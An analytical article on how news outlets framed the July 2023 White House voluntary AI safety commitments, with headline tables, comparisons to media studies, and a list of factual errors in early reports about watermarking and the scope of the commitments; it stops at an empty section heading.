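# Press reception of the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

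## What the companies signed and how reporters learned of it

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight pledges on safety, security and trust that seven American technology companies made on 21 July 2023, after months of talks with President Joe Biden's administration. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the scope of the text changed at the same time. The pledges were not legally binding. News organisations covered the July announcement heavily and disagreed, sometimes within a single article, about how much the companies had actually promised.

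The commitments followed the sudden success of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, companies and investors were spending billions of dollars on the technology, according to the Fox Business article *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to make voluntary commitments on AI safety*. In May 2023, industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

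In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris led a White House meeting with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a press call the evening before, recorded in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. An official replied that the companies had an important responsibility and that the meeting would cover how they meant to fulfil their pledges. The same question dominated much of the July coverage.

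Congress had passed no general AI law. Senators and representatives had introduced bills to license AI companies, create a federal agency and protect personal data, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was running listening sessions to teach his colleagues about AI. But members were far from agreeing on rules, according to a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. The administration could get a voluntary deal without Congress. White House aides told Bloomberg Government that the deal had involved months of behind-the-scenes work (*Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push*, 2023). The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments before the announcement.

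### The eight commitments

The White House published two texts on 21 July. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet for the press and public, names the seven companies and describes each undertaking in about two sentences. The longer commitments document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has the full wording but does not name the companies. It refers throughout to "companies making this commitment".

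In the order of the commitments document, the companies undertook to:

1. Red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. The tests should draw on independent experts and look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For this they would set up or join a forum that develops common standards.
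3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Only staff who need the weights for their jobs should have access, and the companies would watch for insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop ways for users to tell that audio or visual content came from an AI system. One method is watermarking, which embeds a signal in the content so that its origin can be detected; another is provenance data, a record of where the content came from. The companies would also build tools to check whether their own system had made a given item. Text is not part of this undertaking.
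6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities and limits, the safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, and effects on fairness and bias.
7. Give priority to research on the societal risks of AI, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and support training for students and workers.

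The commitments vary greatly in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can look up whether a company runs a bug bounty that covers its AI systems. It is much harder to say what would count as breaking the seventh or eighth commitment, since a company could satisfy either with work it would have done anyway. The opening verbs also differ, as companies "commit to" red-teaming but only "work toward" information sharing.

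### What the text covered, and for how long

A short scope clause before the list narrows the commitments considerably. Those that mention "particular models" cover only generative models that rank as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

Read literally, the clause means that the model-specific promises applied only to the next generation of models and covered nothing the public could use on the day of the announcement. Five of the eight undertakings (red-teaming, protecting weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarking and public reports) are limited to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three have no such limit. The commitments give no measure of "overall more powerful", such as a quantity of computing power or a test score, and it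 is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date a company releases its next model. Under the second reading, a company that trailed its rivals could release a strong new model that the clause did not cover.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording sets no date and presupposes that regulation would come. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that AI would require new laws and oversight.

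The companies were to begin "immediately", but the document set no deadline for finishing and no penalty for failing to comply. It also included no auditor and no procedure for deciding whether the companies had done what they promised. When reporters asked, officials could not give a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks, Axios reported in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" in the federal government to enforce the commitments, and that legislation was also needed. NPR's story, carried by Michigan Public as *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to its word.

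The fact sheet omits both the scope clause and the sentence on duration. In it, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release" and to making sure that users know when "content" is AI-generated, with no restriction to sound and images. The fact sheet mentions a coming executive order and bipartisan legislation, but it describes the commitments as "a critical step toward developing responsible AI", a warmer phrase than "only a first step". A reporter who worked from the fact sheet alone would have thought the companies' promises were broader than they were.

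### From the Thursday briefing to Biden's remarks

White House officials told reporters about the deal a day early, in a call on Thursday 20 July held on condition of anonymity. According to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), an official named the seven companies, explained that the watermarking system would label audio and video, and said that an executive order was coming (Biden signed it, as Executive Order 14110, that October). The official said the aim was to get every company to adopt practices that some, including OpenAI, already followed. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported the further claim that the commitments would in some cases change what the companies did. Officials also said that other firms would be welcome to join, but would not confirm that any was about to.

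Zients gave interviews around the same time, and more than one outlet quoted his line that the companies "can't grade their own homework."

The first stories appeared before dawn on Friday. Dow Jones Newswires timestamped the Wall Street Journal's report by Siddiqui and Seetharaman (2023), *White House Says Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree to AI Safeguards*, at 5:00 a.m. Eastern. Fortune ran an Associated Press story as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), with a timestamp of 5:42 a.m. By 7:44 a.m., Bloomberg had updated its report with a comment from Meta.

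The White House probably embargoed the July briefing, giving reporters the information on condition that they not publish it before a set hour. It had done so in May, when a press officer told reporters at the start and end of an evening call that the call and the fact sheet were under embargo until 5:00 the next morning. In July, the call took place on a Thursday, and a newspaper published a detailed story, including an interview with the chief of staff, at exactly 5:00 on Friday morning. None of the outlets that described the July call (Roll Call, FedScoop, NPR and Axios) mentioned an embargo, so this is an inference from the timing and the precedent.

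It is also unclear which of the two texts the early reporters had. Much of the first coverage closely follows the fact sheet. But an Axios story written before Friday's meeting quoted the phrase "domain experts", which appears in the commitments document but not in the fact sheet. Either Axios had the longer document that morning or an official had used the phrase aloud.

The ceremony came last. David Smith of the Guardian was the pool reporter, who attends on behalf of the wider press corps and circulates notes. The pool gathered in the Roosevelt Room shortly before 1:20 p.m., and Smith (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, recorded that Biden walked in, joked "I'm the AI", and spoke for five and a half minutes. Only Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent executives with the title of president, and Amazon sent the head of its cloud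 business. When Biden finished, a reporter called out a question about Chinese hacking of cabinet officials, but he left without answering it or taking questions about the commitments.

In a speech lasting a few minutes, Biden said, "These commitments are real, and they're concrete," according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But he later called them "a promising step" and said that managing the risks of AI would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". By 2:02 p.m. Bloomberg had published a second story, Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), built around the speech. Any report from early that morning, before the speech, relied on the Thursday call, the written material, interviews and what the reporters already knew about the companies.

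Siddiqui and Seetharaman wrote in their 5:00 a.m. story that the commitments lacked enforcement mechanisms and largely matched what the companies were already doing or had promised to do. Scepticism was therefore part of the coverage from the first hour and did not depend on critics reading the text and responding.

### Three frames

A frame is the aspect of an event that a news report emphasizes, which suggests to readers what the event means. Two reports can contain the same accurate facts and still leave different impressions because one opens with the companies' promises and the other with the lack of penalties. Three frames cover most of the reporting on the commitments. The headlines below are invented examples, each showing a single frame.

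Stories that use the agreement frame report that companies have accepted safeguards, as in "Seven AI giants agree to White House safety rules". They present the companies and the president as the ones acting, and spend most of their length listing the commitments.

The first-step frame presents the commitments as a start that should be followed by law, as in "AI companies make safety pledges as Washington works on binding rules". This frame puts the executive order and the bills in Congress in the main story rather than in the background near the end.

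Reports with the weakness frame stress that the commitments are voluntary, unenforceable, vague or already company practice, as in "Tech firms promise safe AI, with no penalty if they fail". Using the word "voluntary" doesn't by itself put a report in this group unless the reporter or editor treats the deal's voluntary nature as a shortcoming, since the White House also used the word in the title of the fact sheet.

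Official material directly supported the first two frames. Biden's words "real" and "concrete" fit the agreement frame, and the commitments document's call for binding obligations matches the first-step frame almost word for word. A reporter who wrote that the commitments were only a beginning may therefore have been expressing doubt or just repeating the administration's position.

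## The headlines of 21 July 2023

In a sample of 27 headlines about the July announcement, 23 used the agreement frame, presenting the event mainly as companies accepting safeguards. One pointed to further government action, one stressed what the deal lacked, and two are hard to classify. No major news outlet called the commitments a breakthrough.

### The sorting rule

The headlines are sorted without regard to the stories beneath them, because the two often differ. A headline falls under the weakness frame if it points to any shortcoming of the deal. If it points to none but refers to coming laws or further government action, it falls under the first-step frame. The rest, in which companies simply agree, pledge, sign or unveil, fall under the agreement frame.

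Each differently worded headline has one row in the table. An outlet that bought a story from the Associated Press (AP) and gave it a new headline has its own row, because an editor there chose the words, but an outlet that printed AP's headline unchanged does not. The 27 headlines belong to 23 separately written stories.

### Safeguards, pledges and watermarks

AP reported in its headline that four named companies and "other tech firms" had agreed to safeguards "set by the White House". AllSides, a site that collects news from across the political spectrum, listed the story that day as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's headline for the story by Siddiqui and Seetharaman was almost the same but opened with "White House Says". Six of the 27 headlines attribute the news to the White House or Biden in this way. The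 others state the agreement as fact.

Reuters and AFP, the other two large agencies, both led with just one of the eight undertakings, the watermark. Reuters ran Bartz and Hu's *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, and AFP's story appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). The German broadcaster DW (2023) also put watermarks in its headline, as, in effect, did The Washington Post with *Top tech firms sign White House pledge to identify AI-generated images* (2023). The choice was understandable, since a label on a fake picture is easy to imagine, and AFP's reporter noted that worry about fakes was growing as the 2024 presidential election approached. But these headlines made the deal look more definite than it was, and three of the four stories wrongly extended the watermark to text. When the trade site Data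 Center Knowledge reprinted the Post's article, it replaced the mention of images with a much broader claim in its headline, *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023).

The New York Times stressed that the administration had got its way. New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, whose deputy director the story quotes, lists it as *Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools* (2023). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the same text under its own headline, which mentioned the pressure at the end. Readers of either headline would think that Biden had made reluctant companies accept limits, but according to the story, the companies also wanted to forestall or shape regulation.

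American broadcasters except NBC used similar language. CBS News' *AI companies agree to voluntary safeguards, Biden announces* is one of only five headlines in the sample with the word "voluntary". PBS ran the AP story by O'Brien and Miller (2023) as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* and other firms. The Stern Center lists NBC's headline as *White House gets AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards, but not new regulations* (2023).

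Trade press headlines mostly described companies as joining or agreeing to something, as in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) and MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree To AI Safeguards Urged By White House*. Crouse's headline for TechRepublic, which begins *OpenAI, Google and More Agree to White House List*, was the only one to give the number of commitments. Yao's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (2023) appeared in AI Business four days after the event.

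Three more headlines come from outlets with large readerships in politics, business and technology. Politico's headline is preserved in a link in an article by Miguel (2023) for the New American. Forbes ran *Tech Giants Make ‘Voluntary’ Pledge To Develop Responsible AI*, and TechCrunch ran *Top AI companies visit the White House to make ‘voluntary’ safety commitments* (2023).

In the table, "n.d." marks a headline without a known day of publication. The undated stories all report the announcement as current news. An ellipsis marks a cut in a long headline.

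| Outlet | Date | Headline | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 21 July | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft … agree to AI safeguards set by the White House | Agreement |
| Fortune (AP story) | 21 July | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow … A.I. safety rules brokered by the Biden administration | Agreement |
| PBS (AP story) | 21 July | White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft … | Agreement |
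| Reuters | 21 July | OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety -White House | Agreement |
| AFP | 21 July | Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations | Agreement |
| DW | 21 July | AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content | Agreement |
| New York Times | 21 July | Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools | Agreement |
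| Honolulu Star-Advertiser (New York Times story) | 21 July | 7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House | Agreement |
| Wall Street Journal | 21 July | White House Says Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree to AI Safeguards | Agreement |
| Washington Post | 21 July | Top tech firms sign White House pledge to identify AI-generated images | Agreement |
| Data Center Knowledge (Washington Post story) | 21 July | Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks | Agreement |
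| CBS News | 21 July | AI companies agree to voluntary safeguards, Biden announces | Agreement |
| NPR | 21 July | The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI | Agreement |
| Bloomberg, morning | 21 July | Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push | Agreement |
| Axios | 21 July | White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge | Agreement |
| Politico | 21 July | White House notches AI agreement with top tech firms | Agreement |
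| SiliconANGLE | 21 July | OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks | Agreement |
| AI Business | 25 July | White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices | Agreement |
| FedScoop | n.d. | OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments | Agreement |
| MediaPost | n.d. | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree To AI Safeguards Urged By White House | Agreement |
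| TechRepublic | n.d. | OpenAI, Google and More Agree to White House List of Eight AI Safety Assurances | Agreement |
| Fox Business | n.d. | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to make voluntary commitments on AI safety | Agreement |
| Roll Call | n.d. | Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says | Agreement |
| Bloomberg, afternoon | 21 July | Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards | First step |
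| NBC | 21 July | White House gets AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards, but not new regulations | Weakness |
| Forbes | 21 July | Tech Giants Make ‘Voluntary’ Pledge To Develop Responsible AI … White House Says | Unclear |
| TechCrunch | 21 July | Top AI companies visit the White House to make ‘voluntary’ safety commitments | Unclear |

Thirteen of the 27 headlines use "agree" or "agreement", and six use "pledge". Twenty-two leave out "voluntary", so someone who read only the headline would usually not have learned that the companies were free to drop the commitments.

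### Four doubtful cases

Forbes and TechCrunch both put quotation marks around "voluntary" in their headlines. Such marks can show that a word comes from a source, or they can express doubt. Forbes was probably just quoting, since its story repeats the marks when it reports what the White House had secured. TechCrunch is harder to judge. It also quotes the phrase "voluntary commitments" in its first paragraph, but adds in the third that "there is no rule or enforcement being proposed here", so the headline may be ironic.

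The "but" in NBC's headline presents the lack of regulation as a shortcoming of the deal. The headline could belong under the first-step frame, because the White House also said that new laws were needed, but NBC did not tell readers that laws were coming.

Bloomberg's afternoon headline combines two frames. "Firms Unveil Safeguards" fits the agreement frame, while Biden's vow implies that the government still had work to do. The vow comes first, so the headline narrowly belongs in the second frame. Bloomberg's morning headline had clearly fit the agreement frame, but Biden spoke between the two, so the change reflects the day's events more than any second thoughts at Bloomberg.

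Reclassifying the Bloomberg, Forbes and TechCrunch headlines under the agreement frame would raise that frame's total from 23 to 26. No reclassification of the doubtful cases could make the agreement frame a minority.

### Did anyone call it a breakthrough?

None of the 27 headlines contains the words "breakthrough", "landmark" or "historic". The words also do not appear in the stories by AP, Reuters, AFP, the New York Times, the Washington Post, CBS or NPR, or in Bloomberg's afternoon report.

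In the third paragraph of their Reuters story, Bartz and Hu wrote that the move was "seen as a win" for the administration's effort to regulate AI, but they did not say who saw it that way. The remark is also about politics, since it means that Biden got something he wanted from the companies, which could be true even if the commitments made nobody safer. Politico's verb "notches" similarly suggests a president adding to his list of wins.

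The stronger praise in the news reports comes from officials. AFP quoted the White House's phrase "a critical step". An anonymous official told the Washington Post that the deal would be "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing", according to the text Data Center Knowledge reprinted. AP's later version attributed to Biden the view that the commitments were an important step.

The trade press went slightly further. Yao wrote that the companies had reached "what could be an unprecedented, voluntary agreement". The hedge was justified, because the Post's story mentions a partial precedent. Nearly two years earlier, the administration had sought public cybersecurity commitments from big technology companies at a similar White House summit. The description closest to "breakthrough" appeared outside the news media, on the lawyer Ralph Losey's blog about law and technology. On 1 August,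 *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* (Losey, 2023) called the deal "a landmark move towards the regulation of generative AI technologies", but went on to describe the commitments as "necessarily ambiguous".

The headlines were mildly worded, so anyone who accused the press of hailing a breakthrough would have to rely on the general impression the headlines left.

### How one headline reached many outlets

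A news agency sells its stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which can keep the agency's headline or write their own. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran AP's headline, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), unchanged on 22 July. Macau Daily Times, the broadcaster NTD (2023) and WBBJ, a local television station in Tennessee, also used it. WTTW News in Chicago changed "firms" to "companies", and KSL in Utah cut a few words.

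The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also ran AFP's watermark story, replacing "expose" with "identify" in *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023). Adding this headline and the six AP reprints to the table brings the sample to 34 headlines, of which 30 use the agreement frame. That share rises only slightly, from 85 to 88 per cent, because the frame was already so common. AP's share grows more, from three of 27 headlines to nine of 34. These are only the reprints that a search found, and the full number was certainly larger.

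How to count reprints depends on whether we want to know how journalists judged the commitments or what the public saw. Six copies of AP's headline reflect one judgement of the commitments and, at most, six decisions to leave the headline unchanged. In some cases no editor made that decision. The Indian site ThePrint carried the Reuters story with a notice that it was "auto generated from the Reuters news service". Each copy still matters for what the public saw, since readers in Hawaii and Tennessee may have seen no other report.

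AP's headline also stayed the same when the agency rewrote its story. The morning version opens with the companies agreeing to safeguards. After Biden spoke, AP put his assessment at the top. NTD published this second version at 4:08 p.m. with the old headline, although it edited the text to call the president "Mr. Biden".

Syndication also spread AP's doubts. In the second paragraph of both versions, AP warns that the commitments do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Further down, it quotes James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who says that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". AFP and the Washington Post used the same statement from Steyer, so a single press release supplied the sceptical quotation for three widely reprinted articles. AFP also included Steyer's praise for the White House, which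 AP left out.

But the headline and first sentence circulated more widely than the rest of the article. ABC News posted AP's opening sentence on Twitter that day, as the blog Joe.My.God. (2023) recorded. Anyone who read only the post would have missed the warning about accountability, which began two sentences later in the article.

### From "safeguards" to "rules"

Fortune ran the AP story under its own headline. AP wrote in its headline that the companies had agreed to "safeguards set by the White House", while Fortune wrote that they had agreed "to follow" a set of "safety rules brokered by the Biden administration".

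Fortune made the headline more accurate by changing "set by" to "brokered", since the companies had negotiated with the administration for months. AP's reporters had used "brokered" in their own first sentence. But Fortune also introduced the word "rules", which made the headline worse because people expect a penalty for breaking a rule, and the commitments had none. The AP text under Fortune's headline uses "rules" twice, both times for something closer to law than a voluntary pledge: the administration's efforts to set rules for high-risk systems, and the "sweeping AI rules" that European Union lawmakers were negotiating.

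PBS instead wrote that the White House "sets" agreements. MediaPost described safeguards "urged by" the White House, the most cautious wording in these headlines about how much power the government had used. MediaPost's first paragraphs closely follow sentences from the Wall Street Journal and AP, which suggests that news agencies and large newspapers influenced coverage even in outlets that had not bought reprints.

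### Sceptical stories under approving headlines

A story's headline was a poor guide to its contents, which suggests that the press did not split into an approving camp and a sceptical one. Most of the longer stories under agreement headlines contain clear criticism, and they differ mainly in how soon it comes.

AP raised its first doubt in its second paragraph, NPR in its fourth and the Washington Post in its fifth. The Post noted there that several companies had already publicly agreed to similar steps. CBS said in its sixth paragraph that the pledges "are broad and leave room for interpretation". The New York Times called the safeguards "only an early, tentative step" in its sixth paragraph and mentioned the lack of enforcement in its eleventh. Later in the article, it described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator". Bloomberg Government's copy of the afternoon story explained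 in its ninth paragraph that companies had to report risks but not eliminate them.

The Reuters and BBC stories contain the least criticism. Reuters raised one uncertainty, about how the watermark would show up when people share content, and quoted no critic. McCallum's BBC story opened with companies that "have committed to managing risks posed by the tech". Near the end, she described the safeguards as a step towards stronger regulation, but she included no one who thought they were weak. Both stories are short, and the Reuters one appeared before Biden's event, so lack of space and time may explain the lack of criticism better than approval does.

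A single story could therefore use all three frames. The Times described the commitments as an agreement in the headline, as a first step in the sixth paragraph, and as weak from the eleventh paragraph on. A reader's impression depended at least as much on how far they read as on which outlet they chose.

### The sample beside larger studies of AI news

The studies below use much larger samples of AI coverage and help to show whether the headlines were typical, though none examined the July commitments as a separate event.

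Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from the New York Times (60), the Washington Post (48) and the Wall Street Journal (100). The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded each article's treatment of AI's benefits and costs, after tests that showed they generally agreed with one another. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of articles and costs in 37 per cent. The papers differed a great deal:

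| Newspaper | Costs dominate | Benefits dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 27% | 58% |

The headlines of 21 July show no such difference, as all three papers used the agreement frame. The Journal, the most positive about AI of the three in the study, was among the first to report that the commitments had no enforcement. An outlet's general attitude to AI seems a weak predictor of how it reported this deal.

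In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of articles that cited no such people. On 21 July, the White House and the companies supplied nearly all of the early information, and both had a stake in the deal looking good. That may have encouraged the agreement frame, although articles in the study that cited politicians or government officials tended to stress costs. Vicsek and colleagues also found that journalists sometimes added criticism in their own voice when all their sources had a stake in the product, most often at the New York Times. The Times's unattributed "lowest common denominator" sentence is criticism of that kind, although the story also quotes an outside critic.

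The largest dataset, from *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), includes July 2023. It contains 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were a comparison group on other subjects. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how positive each article was and infer its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it.

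North American articles about AI had a 33.1 per cent probability of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more likely to be negative, at 40.8 per cent. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral about AI, but this gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the generally darker tone of North American articles.

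The count of 23 agreement headlines out of 27 is compatible with Piper and Pearman's finding of a cautionary press. They counted an article as cautionary if its moral included a word such as "safety", "security", "trust" or "responsibility", and the first three are the White House's own principles for the commitments. A story that approved of the companies' safeguards could easily count as cautionary, because its lesson would be that AI needs safeguards. The study measures worry about AI, while the frames in the table concern the value of one deal, and a journalist could be worried about AI and pleased with the deal. The study's measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the two models' rankings of the most common moral keywords agreed only to a low or moderate degree, though human checkers found most of the keywords relevant.

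Two other studies cover the same months or newspapers. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed, and a recurring message that AI was inevitable but its course was still open. The July headlines fit that message well, since they show companies accepting limits on a technology whose arrival nobody questions. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal and found that reporters discussed social and economic effects most often, and that the newspapers placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. This is consistent with headlines about governments and companies, but it is little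 evidence of whether reporters thought a voluntary deal was enough.

These studies started from databases or fixed selection rules. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), drew 300 articles at random, 100 each from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The 27 headlines from July are a convenience sample, so the 85 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole press. Free pages, American outlets and stories with many reprints are probably overrepresented. No second coder tested the sorting rule. Headlines also change during the day. Politico's surviving headline lacks the word "voluntary", but the story's web address contains "voluntary deal", which suggests that an earlier headline included it.

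The sample also has no headline from the BBC, the Guardian, The Hollywood Reporter, The Register or Breitbart. McCallum's opening sentence suggests that the BBC headline would count as agreement. Even if all five headlines fit the weakness frame, 23 of the 32 would still fit the agreement frame.

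## Where the first reports departed from the text

Most of the factual errors in the July coverage made the commitments look stronger than they were. Reporters wrote that companies would watermark text, which none had promised, and that outside checks would cover products that the scope clause excluded. The table compares six claims with the commitments document.

| Press claim | Reported by | Commitments document | What a reader would have wrongly believed |
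|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will watermark text | Reuters, DW, Axios, Washington Post | "audio or visual content" from later systems in scope | A chatbot's essay or email would carry a hidden mark |
| Third parties will oversee "commercial AI systems" | AP, early versions | Red-teaming of "new models within scope" | Outsiders would supervise ChatGPT and other products already on sale |
| Test results will be public | BBC | Results on dangerous capabilities only where disclosure is "responsible" | The public would see everything the testers found |
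| Companies will report "on a regular basis" | New York Times, BBC | One report for each significant new model in scope | Reports would follow a schedule and cover existing products |
| AI will be free of bias | Reuters | Companies will "prioritize research" on bias | The companies had promised a result |
| The White House set the safeguards | AP headline | "commitments that companies are making" | The government had written the terms alone |

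### The watermark on text

Bartz and Hu wrote in their Reuters story that the companies would watermark "all forms of content", and put text first in the list that followed. Arab News ran a later version of their story, which included Schumer's praise for the deal, and repeated the claim in the bullet points above it. The Washington Post, as reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, wrote that the companies would alert the public to any AI-made "image, video or text". Axios wrote of "text, images or other creations". These wordings differ enough that the reporters probably weren't copying one another. Each may have taken the fact sheet's word "content" to include text, as most people would.

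DW also listed text among the things to be watermarked, but its next paragraph quoted a White House official who said that the system "applies to audio and visual content". DW credited Reuters, AFP and AP. The text claim appears in the Reuters story and the official's words in the AFP story that The Star ran, so an editor seems to have combined the two reports without noticing that they disagreed. AFP itself mentioned only images and audio.

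The mistake concerned the kind of AI that most people were using. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text, and called its omission a missed opportunity. He added that paraphrasing can defeat a watermark on text. His comments appear in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), in which CNAS researchers annotated the fact sheet line by line. A teacher who read Reuters that Friday might have expected help in spotting essays written by ChatGPT, which the companies had not offered.

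Even for pictures and sound, the promise was narrower than these reports suggested. It covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the White House text gave no date for developing one. An image generator already on the market could keep producing unmarked pictures indefinitely without breaking the commitment. Companies could also leave unmarked any material that nobody would mistake for reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

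### How AP changed its story

AP first reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight of "commercial AI systems". Four copies of the story show that by the next day the phrase had become "the next generation of AI systems".

| Copy | What third parties would oversee | Scope clause | What the watermark would mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, 21 July, 5:42 a.m. | "commercial AI systems" | Absent | Images |
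| PBS, 21 July, 12:09 p.m. | "commercial AI systems" | Absent | Images |
| NTD, 21 July, 4:08 p.m. | "commercial AI systems" | Quoted near the end | Images |
| Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 22 July | "the next generation of AI systems" | Quoted near the end | Images or audio |

The insurance trade site Claims Journal (2023) ran the final wording on 24 July.

AP's story contradicted itself for a time on Friday. AP said in the second paragraph that there would be oversight of commercial systems, but explained near the end that the pledge "mostly only applies" to models more powerful than those available. AP's reporters probably first read the commitments document, or first had time to use it, between the noon and four o'clock versions. The four o'clock version also mentions tests for AI that could control physical systems or "self-replicate", details that are in the document but not in the fact sheet.

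The change of phrase mattered because the scope clause covers only new models more powerful than the current frontier, which it says includes GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the models behind OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. Excluding these models does not affect testing before release, because they had already been released. It does greatly affect public reports and rewards for finding flaws, which the companies could have extended to existing products straight away.

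"Next generation" was a better description but still too broad. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, noted that the commitments would not apply to future systems that were only as capable as GPT-4, and seemingly not to systems built for a narrow purpose, so a company's next model might not be covered. Meta's Llama 2, released the week of the announcement, also fell outside the clause, which covered only new models more powerful than any already released. Paul Scharre wrote in the same CNAS commentary that a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards had appeared online within a day. In the BBC story, McCallum mentioned Llama 2's launch but did not say that the promises about particular models excluded it.

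### Who reported the scope clause

Few news organisations told readers that models already on sale were excluded. AP did so from Friday afternoon, and its qualifier "mostly" was correct, because three of the eight commitments have no such limit. Bloomberg Government implied the exclusion by writing that the companies would test "new" systems, but that wording did not show that weaker new systems were also exempt.

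The clause does not appear in the stories by AFP, the BBC, the New York Times, the Washington Post, NPR, Axios or DW, or in the two fullest Reuters versions. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* also omits it, though it covers the commitments in some detail.

Specialists were quicker to notice the clause. CNAS published its commentary on 24 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained to clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would "apply only to the next generation" of generative models. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research blog, Ee and O'Brien counted the clause in the deal's favour because it targeted the most advanced models. Fist partly agreed. He thought frontier systems were an important category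 to regulate, and that getting pledges from everyone able to build narrower systems would be nearly impossible.

The promises about specific models covered nothing then on sale. There was a respectable case for this limit and an obvious objection to it, but most newspaper readers heard neither. The sceptical stories also missed the limit, though it was some of the best evidence for their argument. Axios complained that there were no yardsticks for judging the companies, and the Times called the terms the lowest common denominator. Their criticism was about enforcement, which a reporter could assess from the word "voluntary" alone.

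### Testing and disclosure

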